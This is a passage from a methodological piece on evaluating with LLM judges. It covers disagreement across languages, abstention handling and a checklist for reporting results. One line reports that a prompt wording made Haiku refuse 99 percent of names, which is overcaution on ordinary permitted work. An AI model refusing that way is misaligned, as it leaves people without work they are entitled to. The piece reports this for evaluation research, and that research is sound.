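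The evidence on language concerns disagreement, not abstention. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that judge and human labels differed by more than 5 percent in 6 of 10 languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, but its chance-corrected agreement across languages was only 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts in one dataset and 0.32 for grades in another. If a judge is less accurate in one language, Jones and colleagues' results suggest that using the same confidence threshold for all languages may widen the accuracy gap. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends that researchers validate a judge in every language they use it for and name any language in which they didn't.

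### What a report should state

- How each agreement figure treats abstentions, since one set of 100 verdicts gave a kappa of 0.80 or 0.38.
- Coverage beside every accuracy figure. Declining 30 hard cases raised a judge's accuracy from 71 to 90 percent.
- The full table of judge and human labels, because the *PowerBench* judge agreed with people 90 percent of the time without finding any harm.
- Separate counts of abstentions, refusals, unreadable outputs and verdicts changed by software. Combining two of these would have nearly doubled Sonnet's apparent rate of formatting errors.
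- The number of verdicts behind every average, which would have revealed that the Portuguese safety scores rested on four questions instead of six.
- Abstention rates by criterion, system, topic and language. In *RefusalBench*, one judge's failures fell mainly on a few model families.
- Totals under at least two rules, plus a comparison on cases judged for both systems, because P and Q changed places between the skip rule and the zero rule.
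- The judge's exact version and prompt. One wording that Pipal and colleagues tried made Haiku refuse 99 percent of names.
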